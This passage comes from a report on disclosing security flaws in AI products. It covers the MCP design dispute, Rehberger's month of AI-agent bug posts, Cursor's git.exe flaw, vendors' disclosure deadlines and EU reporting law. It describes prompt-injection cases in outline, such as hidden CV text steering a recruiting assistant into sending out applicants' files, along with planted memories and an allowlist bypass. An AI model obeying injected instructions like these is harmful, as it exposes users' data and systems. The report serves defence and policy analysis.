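The best argument for Anthropic's position is that MCP needs to start many kinds of tools, and restricting them makes the standard less useful. BD TechTalks' *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* calls this flexibility the core of the defence. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* accepts that developers are responsible for what they build. It adds that GitHub's MCP installation withstood OX's tests, so a careful developer can use the design safely.

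The Model Context Protocol project's security policy also warns that STDIO "is not a sandbox". A malicious tool can already run code on the user's machine because the user started it, but OX's complaint is mainly about who chooses which program starts.

OX wanted Anthropic to make the change once, in its own libraries, so that every application built on them would benefit. One of its suggestions was an allowlist, which restricts applications to approved commands. But the coding platform Flowise already had an allowlist, and OX got past it because one of the approved programs could run other commands. An allowlist in Anthropic's libraries might fail the same way.

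LiteLLM's fix includes an allowlist of seven programs, including the one OX had used against Flowise. According to *Security Update* (Dholakia and Jaffer, 2026), LiteLLM also restricted its tool-testing feature to administrators. That restriction may matter more than the allowlist, because an attacker with an ordinary account can no longer reach the feature.

OX's other, stronger proposals were to make Anthropic's libraries start only tools described in a fixed list, or to make developers switch on a clearly labelled "dangerous mode" before an application could build commands from changing input. The second would have kept the flexibility for anyone who needed it. Anthropic declined all the proposals and instead changed its security guidance to recommend using STDIO connections "with caution".

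If an application lets a stranger choose the command, its maker has to fix that flaw whatever Anthropic does with the protocol. But Anthropic's refusal left many small projects to solve the same problem separately, with uneven results. SecurityWeek reports that the disclosures led to patches for more than ten high and critical vulnerabilities, but OX's table of ten affected products lists three as patched, one with a warning, and six only as "reported".

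### Rehberger's month of disclosures

Johann Rehberger, the researcher who planted false memories in Gemini, published roughly one post a day in August 2025 about flaws in AI agents. He focused on coding agents and found vulnerabilities in every one he reviewed. In *The Summer of Johann*, Willison (2025) counted ten affected products by mid-August.

Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* lists 29 posts, which name 15 products. Four posts are about the coding tool Windsurf, and three each are about Amp Code, Devin, Google's Jules and Amazon Q Developer.

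Rehberger had reported the flaws privately before publishing them. In Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he writes that many vendors fixed flaws quickly, some within days. Others ignored his reports for months, and a few stopped replying. Some flaws were still unfixed when the series began.

He doesn't give a number for any of these groups, and the post titles aren't enough for a reliable count. Two of the 29 titles, both about Amp Code, announce a fix. Two more, about Claude Code and GitHub Copilot, cite a CVE, but a flaw can have a CVE without being fixed. The other 25 don't give the outcome.

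Rehberger thought some vendors were unsure how to handle prompt injection but kept adding riskier features. According to Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), the series was partly meant to get unresponsive vendors to act by drawing attention to them.

### Help from outside

Before publishing, a researcher can ask CERT/CC or a national coordination centre to look for a responsive contact at the vendor and pass on the report. These coordinators are particularly useful when several vendors share a flaw, as in the git.exe and MCP cases, because they can arrange for everyone to publish together. They generally can't order a vendor to fix anything. Neither Mindgard's timeline nor Tenable's mentions contacting a coordinator.

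Bounty platforms also mediate, though the vendor is their customer. HackerOne reproduced the flaw Mindgard had reported, reopened the report and contacted Cursor again in March, but it couldn't get Cursor to answer.

Other organisations can at least warn the public. Cursor hadn't assigned a CVE for the git.exe flaw, so the security company VulnCheck did so three days after Mindgard published. VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026) gives the flaw a high CVSS score of 8.8. Within an hour, CISA had added its own assessment, noting that a working demonstration was public and that a successful attack gives the attacker total control. Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, listed the flaw the same day in *CVE-2026-63093* (2026).

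Customers couldn't learn from these notices which version was safe. VulnCheck's record listed only version 3.2.16, the last one Mindgard had tested, and two weeks later it still listed no fixed version. In a forum thread titled *Request for official public advisory or changelog entry*, a customer wrote that their security team had stopped the company's use of Cursor after the disclosure. The customer wanted to resume using it but had only press reports of a fix, which most security reviewers wouldn't accept in place of a vendor's statement.

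### Did publication lead to fixes?

Cursor fixed the git.exe flaw, but perhaps not because Mindgard published it. The customer in the forum thread quoted press reports in which Cursor said it had addressed the problem on 13 July, the day before publication. *Cursor Quietly Patches High-Severity Git Vulnerability* (Ofonagoro, 2026) also dates the patch to shortly before Mindgard's post. Cursor's own statement of 15 July didn't mention a fix. In August, the company added that Cursor no longer looked for Git in the open folder, and told users to install version 3.13.25 or later. Cursor staff confirmed in the thread that this was a change to the code, in addition to Workspace Trust.

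If the July date is right, the fix came 42 days after Mindgard told HackerOne that it would publish. Cursor may have been responding to that threat, assuming HackerOne passed it on, or the timing could be a coincidence. Publication clearly got Cursor to talk, since it explained itself within a day of the post after almost six months of silence.

The other cases are less encouraging. Anthropic told OX that it had no objection to publication and did not change the protocol's design. Google rejected the report about invisible characters a year after HiddenLayer had publicised the same basic weakness. Tenable's advisory on ChatGPT still lists no solution, although OpenAI may have fixed the flaw later without telling Tenable.

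Many vendors don't finish fixing flaws before they are made public, even when researchers have warned them. *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (The Hacker News, September 2026) described eight flaws in seven coding agents that let a downloaded repository run commands, and four of the flaws were still unpatched.

### For and against full disclosure

The strongest reason to publish an unfixed flaw is that users can then protect themselves. Mindgard advised companies to stop Windows from running programs with the dangerous name inside project folders, and advised everyone else to open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. It could hardly have given companies that advice without revealing the whole flaw.

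That also made the attack easy to copy. Mindgard says Cursor has more than seven million users, and most of those on Windows probably never saw the advice. Attackers are more likely than the average developer to follow security news, so publishing helps them sooner than it helps most potential victims. Mindgard sells security testing for AI products and benefits from the attention, so readers have some reason to be sceptical of its claim that publication was the only option left.

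Still, attackers learned less from Mindgard's disclosure than they would from most, because the trick had been public since at least 2020 and Cymulate had described the same problem in Cursor's competitors a month earlier. By contrast, publishing the details of EchoLeak before the fix would have saved attackers months of work.

If a vendor doesn't respond to a report of a flaw like EchoLeak, the researcher could name the product, describe the danger and suggest precautions, but withhold the steps for exploiting it. Tenable could have warned people not to have ChatGPT summarise pages with public comments, while leaving out how to pass instructions through SearchGPT. But a vendor can more easily dismiss a warning that nobody else can check.

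Publishing a vulnerability is less dangerous for a hosted service like ChatGPT than for installed software like Cursor, if it prompts a quick fix. With installed software, attackers can keep using the published details against anyone who hasn't updated.

When a vendor rejects a report, the researcher has less reason to delay publication. After Google closed HiddenLayer's report as intended behaviour, more months of secrecy were unlikely to produce a fix, and users who didn't know about the problem would have kept trusting the assistant's warnings. When a vendor doesn't reply, the researcher can't tell whether a fix is a week away or not coming at all. Mindgard handled this sensibly by giving six weeks' notice before publishing. If Cursor did finish its fix on 13 July, that notice may have protected more users than the post did.

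## How long should a researcher wait before publishing?

Most published deadlines give a vendor 30 to 90 days to fix a flaw before the researcher discloses it. AI has strengthened the case for the shorter end of that range, especially for software that customers install. For a hosted AI assistant, 90 days is still a sensible limit if the vendor reduces the risk well before then, because some fixes take months and others can easily copy a published prompt.

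### Where 45 and 90 days come from

CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish flaws 45 days after the initial report, whether or not a patch existed. Its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* still sets that limit. In its advice to vendors, CERT/CC counts the days from its first attempt to contact them, so a vendor can't gain time by not replying.

According to *Disclosure timing*, CERT/CC may publish before its 45-day deadline if attackers are using the flaw, the threat is especially serious, or the vendor doesn't respond or denies that the flaw exists. It allows longer if the fix requires changes to a technical standard or to the core of an operating system. It doesn't use a 30-day limit because it considers 45 days tough enough for a large organisation and doubts that a shorter deadline would help.

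The 90-day convention comes from Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. Under its *90+30 policy*, the 90 days start when the team notifies the vendor. If the vendor releases a patch within that time, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the patch. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on day 83, Project Zero publishes on day 113.

If the vendor hasn't patched the flaw by day 90, Project Zero publishes the details. A vendor that commits to a patch within another 14 days can get an extension, and Project Zero then publishes the details on day 120. If attackers are already exploiting the flaw, the vendor has only 7 days, with a possible extension of 3.

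Willis (2021) introduced the extra 30 days to give users time to install the patch. Under the previous year's rules, Project Zero published on day 90 even if the vendor had released its patch on day 89.

Google's researchers had earlier let vendors choose the publication date for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months, according to Project Zero (2019). After the team adopted deadlines, one vendor responded 40% faster. By July 2025, vendors had met the deadline for 95.5% of 2,131 flaws. Project Zero has granted only ten longer exceptions, including 216 days for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown.

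A less famous researcher may not get the same results as Project Zero, which understands that some vendors put its reports ahead of reports without a deadline. This suggests that deadlines work, but also that part of the improvement came from vendors putting off other researchers' reports.

Since July 2025, Project Zero has also announced each report within about a week of making it. The announcement names the vendor and product and gives the deadline, but leaves out technical details. Willis (2025) explains that this warns companies that build on the affected software, which are often slow to pass fixes on to their users.

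### Windows used by AI security firms

HiddenLayer, which reported the Gmail phishing attack, gives vendors less time. Its *Responsible disclosure policy* sets a 60-day window that starts when HiddenLayer discovers the flaw or receives a written report of it. If its researchers then spend two weeks preparing a report for the vendor, the vendor has 46 days left.

HiddenLayer may wait another 30 days if, for example, the vendor has stayed in touch and is about to release a patch. It publishes after 45 days if the vendor doesn't acknowledge the report within 15 days. It may also publish sooner if attackers are exploiting a severe flaw or the potential harm is serious.

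Mindgard's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives two incompatible deadlines. Mindgard first says it enforces a 90-day limit, then says it will publish the details 30 days after its initial report. Mindgard may follow the 30-day deadline in practice, because its emergency provisions also refer to acting before day 30. Mindgard can extend the deadline by up to 30 days at a time while the vendor makes progress.

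Mindgard followed neither figure in the Cursor case and waited 211 days before publishing. That was generous to Cursor, but vendors can't tell from the policy when to expect publication.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell other vendors

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets some of the shortest deadlines. It covers flaws Anthropic finds in open-source software, and in closed-source software it has permission to test. For reports sent on or after 1 January 2027, Anthropic aims to publish critical and high-severity flaws after 30 days and all others after 45, or when a patch appears, if sooner. Earlier reports keep the old 90-day deadline.

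A vendor that is making progress can ask for 14 more days. If attackers are exploiting the flaw, Anthropic aims to publish after 7 days, with a possible extension of another 7. If a maintainer doesn't respond within 15 days, Anthropic plans to involve an outside coordinator and publish when the original deadline expires.

Anthropic usually accepts the maintainer's severity rating, so a maintainer who rates a flaw medium instead of high gets 15 more days. Once there is a patch, Anthropic generally waits another 30 days before publishing full technical details. It may shorten that period if the details are already public, or lengthen it if the patch is unusually hard to install.

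OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) does not commit the company to "strict publication timelines." OpenAI says it usually publishes only with the vendor's explicit consent, but it may publish without it if attackers are exploiting the flaw, or if the vendor can't be reached or hasn't acted with appropriate diligence.

OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) defends an open-ended disclosure window on the grounds that AI will find more bugs, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix. Some bugs may need more time, but having no deadline removes the pressure that Project Zero found useful. Outsiders also can't know when OpenAI will decide that a vendor has been too slow.

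In October 2026, OpenAI proposed a process for critical flaws in widely used software. Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, describes its five stages:

1. Maintainers and researchers confirm the flaw and prepare a fix, then use AI models to look for ways around it.
2. Some affected organisations, such as software distributors and hosting companies, get early notice so that they can prepare.
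3. Responders bring in government agencies.
4. Once the plans are settled, maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the patch is out, responders publish guidance and help operators install it.

The plan has no fixed number of days, and OpenAI is asking maintainers and others how long the window should be. Responders would reconsider the date if the flaw leaked, attackers began using it, a public patch revealed it, or a stalled fix put users at greater risk.

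OpenAI based the plan on its two-month response to critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs much of the web. *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled* (Krazit, 2026) reports that the companies involved almost kept the flaws secret until the patches were ready, but the process failed at the end.

Early notice gives defenders time to prepare, but by default Project Zero doesn't share its reports with affected third parties because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower patches. OpenAI's approach is easier to justify for PHP, where hosting companies could protect many websites, than for a flaw that only one vendor can fix.

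### One report under five policies

Suppose a researcher sends a vendor a high-severity report on 4 January 2027, and attackers aren't exploiting the flaw. The table shows when each organisation would publish under its rules if the vendor hadn't released a fix.

| Policy | When the clock starts | Due date | With an extension |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | Report to the vendor | 3 February (30 days) | 17 February |
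| CERT/CC | First attempt to contact the vendor | 18 February (45 days) | Negotiable |
| HiddenLayer | Discovery, assumed here to be 4 January | 5 March (60 days) | 4 April |
| Project Zero | Notification of the vendor | 4 April (90 days) | 4 May, if the vendor releases a patch by 18 April |
| Mindgard | First report | 3 February or 4 April | Up to 30 days at a time |

The 30-day and 90-day policies lead to the same publication date when the vendor patches quickly. For example, if the vendor releases a patch on 24 January, Anthropic and Project Zero would both normally publish the full details on 23 February.

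But if the patch takes until 5 March, Project Zero would still wait until 4 April to publish the details. Anthropic's deadline would expire on 3 February, or on 17 February with the extension, so the flaw could be public for 16 to 30 days before the patch.

Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* suggests how often this might happen. On 3 November 2026, it listed fix times for 57 flaws that the team had reported that year. Vendors had fixed 19 of them within 30 days, 29 within 45 days, and 54 within 90 days. These figures make vendors look faster than they were because they leave out flaws that were still unfixed.

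None of the 57 was in an AI assistant. Of the 14 dated AI fixes described earlier, only two took 30 days or less and eight took 90 days or less. A strict 30-day limit would have made 12 of these flaws public before the vendor fixed them.

### Do these companies accept deadlines for their own products?

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a deadline after which a researcher may reveal a flaw in its products. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, asks researchers not to reveal even the existence of a flaw until they receive written notice from the company. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days, but it sets no deadline for giving that notice. Its 30-day and 45-day limits don't cover reports it receives.

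Anthropic also says it fully supports researchers' right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. A researcher who gets no notice for six months would have to decide which of these statements to rely on.

OpenAI (2025) asks researchers to keep a flaw private while it works on a fix. Once it has a fix or "sufficient mitigation", it will agree a publication date with them. It sets no deadline for itself or for other companies. However, it reserves the right to publish another company's flaw if that company isn't diligent, and its terms for its own products don't mention the same right for researchers.

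HiddenLayer gives other companies 60 days but asks for at least 90 days' notice before anyone reveals a flaw in its own products.

Google does better, at least when Project Zero finds the flaw. The team applies the same process to Google's products as to everyone else's. Of the six overdue, unfixed reports on its list on 3 November, five were for Google's Android software or Pixel phones. Two of them had been open for 231 days. A deadline doesn't guarantee a fix, even at Google, but the list lets anyone see that Google is late.

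It would be fairer for Anthropic to accept the deadlines it sets for others when the problem is a conventional bug in its own products, with longer extensions for problems that require retraining a model. A vendor could reasonably object that outsiders don't know how complicated its systems are, but Anthropic doesn't know the inner workings of every open-source project either, and many of those projects have far fewer engineers.

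### The argument that 90 days is too long

Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at Cloudflare, argues that AI has made the 90-day window obsolete. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, he thinks the window depends on four assumptions: the researcher is probably the only person who has found the flaw, anyone else who finds it will be slow, the vendor has a head start on the patch, and attackers need days or weeks to turn a patch into an attack.

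Anand's experience contradicts the first two. When he reported a flaw that let customers of an online store get items for free, he was the eleventh person to report it in about six weeks. He suspects that others had found the flaw and not reported it.

As a rough calculation, suppose people keep finding a flaw at that rate and each has a 5% chance of being malicious (the 5% is invented). About 8 people would find it within 30 days, with a 34% chance that at least one was malicious. Within 90 days, about 24 people would find it, and the chance would rise to 71%. Most flaws probably attract fewer finders, since Anand chose a striking example, but the risk still grows with time.

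Anand also tested how quickly an attacker could turn a patch into an attack. After the developers of React, a popular tool for building websites, released several security fixes, he used a language model to compare the old and new code. He had a working attack in 30 minutes, while similar work used to take experienced specialists days. The attack could only make a test application unavailable, which is less serious than stealing data.

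The Linux flaw Dirty Frag shows that an embargo doesn't always give defenders a head start. Its discoverer, Hyunwoo Kim, had agreed on a five-day embargo with the makers of Linux distributions. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same kind of flaw published it, before any distribution had a patch. Microsoft confirmed that attackers were using it within 24 hours.

Duplicate discoveries are a good reason to fix flaws sooner. The 30-minute attack is mainly a reason for customers to install patches sooner, but it also weakens the case for withholding details for 30 days after a patch. Project Zero had already observed that attackers quickly work out a flaw from its patch, even when the vendor and researcher withhold the technical data. If AI makes that work easy, the 30-day delay may now keep more information from defenders than from attackers.

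Attackers may also be able to work from public clues, without a finished patch. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn such clues into working attacks, which makes embargoes on open-source flaws less effective. Project Zero's early announcements could become riskier for the same reason. Willis expected them not to materially help attackers, but an AI agent can search a named component for flaws much faster than a person could in 2025.

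### The case against much shorter deadlines

A deadline protects users only if it leads to a faster fix. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Some of the reports were only days old, so the share will rise. But if maintainers can't keep up, a 30-day deadline will mostly make more unpatched flaws public.

Maintainers may also have to check whether a reported flaw is real. Outside security firms confirmed 94% of the flaws they reviewed for Anthropic, but Anthropic sent 3,225 of its 5,087 reports without this outside review, in some cases because maintainers had asked for unchecked findings. OpenAI acknowledges in *Patch the Planet* (2026) that maintainers are sorting more reports with the same limited time and resources.

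In its policy, Anthropic promises to contact a project before sending large numbers of reports and to try to agree on a pace for them. It also includes a suggested patch where it can, which may save maintainers days of work. They still have to test the patch, since it may fix the flaw but break something that users depend on.

Rushing can also cause problems after the release. In November 2026, outages hit Microsoft, Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the US Federal Aviation Administration. Hendrix and Faler cite press reports suggesting that hurried patching was breaking systems. They also note that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, saw signs that the surge in patches had peaked. If he is right, maintainers may soon find short deadlines easier to meet.

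Shorter deadlines also weaken Project Zero's main defence of publishing unfixed flaws. It argues that revealing a few of them barely helps attackers, who usually still need to do substantial work to build a reliable attack. Project Zero had published only 95 flaws without a patch by July 2025. A company that finds thousands of flaws with AI could exceed that number in a month, and attackers can use AI for some of the remaining work.

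Writing for the software company Red Hat, Fox (2026) replies in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that AI's speed doesn't remove the need for a process that depends on people and trust. The PHP response gives this view some support. The people involved kept the flaws quiet for most of two months, even though, as Anand would predict, the security companies Calif and Wiz found one of them independently.

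Anthropic's short default deadline, with an extension for vendors who are making progress, seems reasonable for a company with a security team. But 14 days may not be enough for a volunteer with dozens of reports waiting. Anthropic can also adjust the deadline for an exceptionally complex fix, and it would be wise to do the same for an overloaded maintainer.

### Which arguments apply to hosted AI products?

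When Google changes Gemini on its own servers, attackers don't receive a patch to study, so Anand's 30-minute attack has little bearing on hosted assistants. Customers also don't need 30 days to install a patch, so the researcher can usually publish as soon as the fix is complete, unless customers still have to replace stolen credentials or change a setting. With installed coding tools such as Cursor, as with other installed software, attackers can study the patch and customers need time to install it.

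Duplicate discoveries are at least as likely for hosted products, because anyone with an account can try a prompt injection in plain English. Microsoft credited three people with finding memory attacks on Copilot.

The overload argument is weaker for companies like Google and Microsoft, which have large engineering teams, than for volunteers. But any vendor can make mistakes when it hurries, as Perplexity did with its first fix for Comet.

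Publishing before a fix is often more dangerous for an AI assistant than for the software Project Zero usually examines. Project Zero notes that attackers prefer public flaws that need little extra work, and many prompt injections need almost none, because the attack is text that anyone can copy. Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak, so a strict 90-day deadline would have left Copilot users exposed to a public flaw they couldn't patch.

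The harder problem is deciding when such a flaw is fixed. Mindgard accepts that the remedy may be a filter, a change to the system prompt or a new way of retrieving documents, and judges it by how well it withstands attacks. A filter that fails when the attack is simply reworded may not count as a complete fix. Mindgard also considers giving vendors more time to retrain a model if they protect users in the meantime.

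A deadline is more useful than waiting for a complete fix that may never exist. Without one, a vendor could keep asking the researcher to stay silent because it was still improving its defences. OpenAI's "sufficient mitigation" standard doesn't require a perfect fix, but its terms don't say how OpenAI will decide what is sufficient. OpenAI also generally doesn't reserve CVEs for flaws on its own servers, so if the researcher stays silent, there may be no public record.

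Suppose Noor reports the Shortlist flaw on 4 January 2027. By 3 February, the vendor requires recruiters to confirm every booking, but hidden text can still raise a candidate's score. Noor could reasonably give the vendor until 4 April to improve the scoring. If the attack still worked then, she could warn recruiters not to rely on the scores, without publishing the exact text she used in the attack. If the vendor instead refused in January to fix the scoring, she could publish then, as Project Zero does when a vendor won't issue a patch.

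## What does the law require of vendors, and how does it protect researchers?

Since 11 September 2026, companies that sell software in the European Union have had 24 hours to warn the authorities after learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in it. They don't have to report a flaw that only a well-meaning researcher has found. The rule clearly covers AI software that people install, but it generally doesn't cover assistants they can use only through a browser. The law does less to protect researchers, who depend largely on promises by prosecutors and vendors not to act against them.

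### Reporting exploited flaws in the EU

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for hardware and software that connect to a device or network. A vendor must report a vulnerability within 24 hours of becoming aware that it is "actively exploited". Under the Act, a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission.

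| Report | Deadline | Main contents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early warning | 24 hours after becoming aware | The exploited flaw, and the EU countries where the product is available |
| Notification | 72 hours after becoming aware | The general nature of the flaw and the attack, and what users can do |
| Final report | 14 days after a fix or mitigation is available | Severity, impact, details of the fix and anything known about the attacker |

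If a vendor confirms at 9 am on Monday 1 February 2027 that thieves are using a flaw in its assistant, the early warning is due by 9 am on Tuesday and the notification by 9 am on Thursday. If the vendor releases a fix on 1 March, the final report is due by 15 March. If it never produces a fix or mitigation, the 14-day period for the final report never starts, though the authorities can ask for interim reports.

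Vendors file these reports on a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each report goes to ENISA and to the response team in the country where the vendor has its main EU establishment. That team normally passes the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available.

When the platform opened, it counted the 72 hours from the early warning instead of from when the vendor became aware, according to cyberresilienceact.eu, an unofficial guide to the Act. A vendor that sent its warning after 20 hours would have seen a deadline 20 hours later than the legal one. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* notes an upgrade on 4 November, which may have corrected this.

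The European Commission published non-binding guidance on the Act in July 2026, which national authorities are likely to follow. *The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), a summary by the German security company Schutzwerk, explains that a vendor becomes aware of exploitation when an initial assessment establishes it with reasonable certainty. Germany's cybersecurity agency added in September that a published exploit is not enough without evidence that someone has used it. So even if the rule had applied in July, when Mindgard published its git.exe attack, that post alone would not have required Cursor to report the flaw.

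The evidence can come from anywhere. Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, a law firm's briefing, gives customer complaints and media reports as examples. This matters for AI products because a prompt injection may leave few traces. A vendor with poor logs could not know about an attack, and so have nothing to report, until a customer noticed something missing.

The vendor must also inform affected users and, where appropriate, all users. If it doesn't inform them in time, the response team may do so itself. This is probably the most useful part of the rule for customers, since many vendors have fixed AI flaws without telling anyone.

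Compulsory reporting gives several government bodies information about a flaw that the vendor hasn't fixed, and any of them could leak it. The Act reduces this risk by requiring only the general nature of the flaw in the 72-hour notification. A response team can also delay sharing a report while the vendor and a researcher are coordinating disclosure. Some risk remains, but it is easier to accept when attackers already know about the flaw.

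Vendors that break the reporting rules can be fined up to €15 million, or up to 2.5% of worldwide annual turnover if that turnover exceeds €600 million. Small companies cannot be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

### Disclosure policies become compulsory in December 2027

Most of the Act's other duties apply from 11 December 2027. Vendors will then have to "put in place and enforce" a policy on coordinated disclosure and provide an address for reports. More than a third of the AI vendors in the 2025 survey had no reporting channel, and any that sell products covered by the Act will need one.

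Vendors must also offer users a contact point that doesn't rely only on automated tools. Mindgard waited a month for a reply from Cursor, and might have heard back sooner if a person had read its messages. The Act encourages bug bounties but doesn't require them.

The Act requires vendors to remedy vulnerabilities "without delay", in relation to the risk, and to provide security updates free of charge, but it sets no deadline in days for a fix. It also doesn't limit how long a vendor may ask a researcher to stay silent, so the voluntary deadlines of 30 to 90 days will still matter.

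The Act is stricter about what happens after a fix. Once a security update is available, the vendor must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and impact, the affected product and what users should do. In justified cases, the vendor can delay publication until users have had a chance to install the update. This should make it unlawful to fix flaws silently in products the Act covers, though the wording suits installed software better than changes a vendor makes on its own servers.

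Some arguments vendors have used to reject reports may also become harder to make. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the guidance, a vendor can't use cost, commercial strategy or its own risk tolerance to decide that a product is secure enough. If it can't adequately reduce a risk, it may have to change the product's design or purpose. Schutzwerk adds that a vendor can't use a vague disclaimer to pass an unsolved design problem to the customer. Cursor's argument that customers choose which repositories to open would need better support than it had in July.

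A vendor that finds a flaw in someone else's component must tell the component's maintainer and also deal with the flaw in its own product. So an application maker affected by the dispute over the Model Context Protocol could not just wait for Anthropic to change its libraries.

Prompt injection is harder to reconcile with the requirement to sell products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities". Read literally, this requirement could keep almost any assistant that handles untrusted text off the market, because nobody knows how to prevent prompt injection completely. But the Act ties the requirement to a risk assessment, and the guidance accepts that vendors can't remove all risk. A sensible reading would therefore allow an assistant that attackers can sometimes manipulate, provided they can't do much harm as a result.

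The Act also requires products to protect stored data against changes the user hasn't authorised, where the risk assessment makes this relevant. Behi's attack on Gemini's memory made such a change.

Products on the market before 11 December 2027 are exempt from these duties unless the vendor substantially modifies them after that date. But the duty to report exploited flaws already applies to them, and according to Addleshaw Goddard it continues after the vendor stops supporting a product. A security fix generally doesn't count as a substantial modification, but a feature that changes the product's purpose or creates new risks might. Since AI vendors often add features, many older products will probably lose the exemption fairly soon.

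### How far the Act reaches hosted AI services

A downloaded app or browser extension is a product under the Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) because it runs on the user's device, while a web application that people use only through a browser generally isn't, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *European Commission guidance on the CRA*.

However, the vendor's servers count as part of an installed product if they process data remotely, the product needs them for at least one of its functions, and the vendor developed the servers' software or had it developed under its responsibility. This applies even if the vendor rents the servers from a cloud company.

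Applied to AI products, the test would probably give these results:

| Product | Covered by the Act? |
| --- | --- |
| Coding assistant installed on a laptop, such as Cursor | Yes |
| Browser with a built-in assistant, such as Comet | Yes, with a stricter assessment before sale |
| Chatbot's mobile app | Yes, including the vendor's own servers that run the model |
| Chatbot available only on a website | Generally not |
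| Another company's model used by an installed app | Not as part of the app, but the app's vendor must check its security |

Suppose attackers exploit a flaw in the servers behind a chatbot. Under the rules in the third and fourth rows, the vendor must report the flaw within 24 hours if it also offers a mobile app that uses those servers, but a competitor with an identical flaw and no app might not have to. Most large AI companies offer apps, so the Act may cover much more of their hosted software than the general rule suggests.

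Business assistants are harder to classify. There is a good argument for including Microsoft 365 Copilot's servers, because it runs inside Office programs that people install. Whether Gemini Enterprise's servers are included would depend on whether customers use it through an installed app or extension, and on which functions need those servers. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle such questions.

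Hosted services outside the Act may still fall under NIS2, an EU directive that covers cloud providers of medium size or larger. These providers must report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72. But NIS2 doesn't require them to report a flaw found by a researcher if nobody is harmed.

### Laws about incidents

Vulnerability rules apply to flaws in a product, and incident rules to harm from any cause. For example, a thief who steals an employee's password may cause an incident without exploiting any flaw in the software.

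The Cyber Resilience Act separately requires vendors to report severe incidents that affect a product's security. The Act's example is an attacker inserting malicious code into the channel a vendor uses to send out updates. The first two deadlines are the same as for exploited flaws, but the final report is due within a month of the 72-hour notification, even if the vendor hasn't finished repairing the damage.

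When personal data leaks, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also applies. The organisation responsible for the data normally has 72 hours to tell its data protection authority. A company that only handles the data on a customer's behalf must inform the customer without undue delay.

The European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* describes a proposal to let companies file all these reports in one place. That would save paperwork, but companies would still have to work out which laws apply to them.

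The EU AI Act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which it considers a systemic risk, to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, according to Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

A voluntary Code of Practice sets specific deadlines for reporting incidents "without undue delay". BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, lists a deadline of two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. Developers can have up to 15 days to report other incidents. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) adds that developers who sign the code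 must send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

Two US states have similar laws for frontier AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, gives them 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will give large developers 72 hours.

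Ordinary data theft would rarely meet California's definition of a critical safety incident. The definition covers death or injury resulting from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A prompt injection that exposed every mailbox at a large company would probably not qualify, even though it would seriously harm that company.

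### One prompt injection, before and after an attack

Suppose Shortlist, the invented recruiting assistant, also has a mobile app, so the Cyber Resilience Act covers it. Noor finds that hidden text in a CV can make Shortlist send out other applicants' files. She tests this in good faith and reports it. In a second version, a thief finds the flaw first and steals real applicants' data from several recruiters.

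| Law | Noor's finding, never exploited | The theft |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber Resilience Act | No report to the authorities | Reports after 24 and 72 hours, then within 14 days of a fix or mitigation |
| General Data Protection Regulation | No report | The vendor tells the recruiters, who normally have 72 hours to tell the regulator |
| EU AI Act's rules for the most capable models | No report | Probably none, since Shortlist's vendor doesn't develop such a model |
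| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No report | Almost certainly none |

Noor's finding triggers none of these reports, because the Cyber Resilience Act expressly exempts flaws found through good-faith testing from reporting. From December 2027, the vendor would still have to fix the flaw and then publish information about it, if the Act covered Shortlist by then.

Microsoft said that EchoLeak affected no customers, so, as with Noor's finding, the 24-hour rule would not have required a report. The rule therefore adds little to how vendors handle reports from researchers, which account for most of the cases described earlier.

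China's rules on vulnerabilities in network products, in force since 1 September 2021, require vendors to report flaws to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within two days, whether or not anyone has exploited them. The rules cover software in general and don't single out AI, so they probably apply to AI applications supplied in China. It is less clear how they apply to an assistant that runs only on the vendor's servers.

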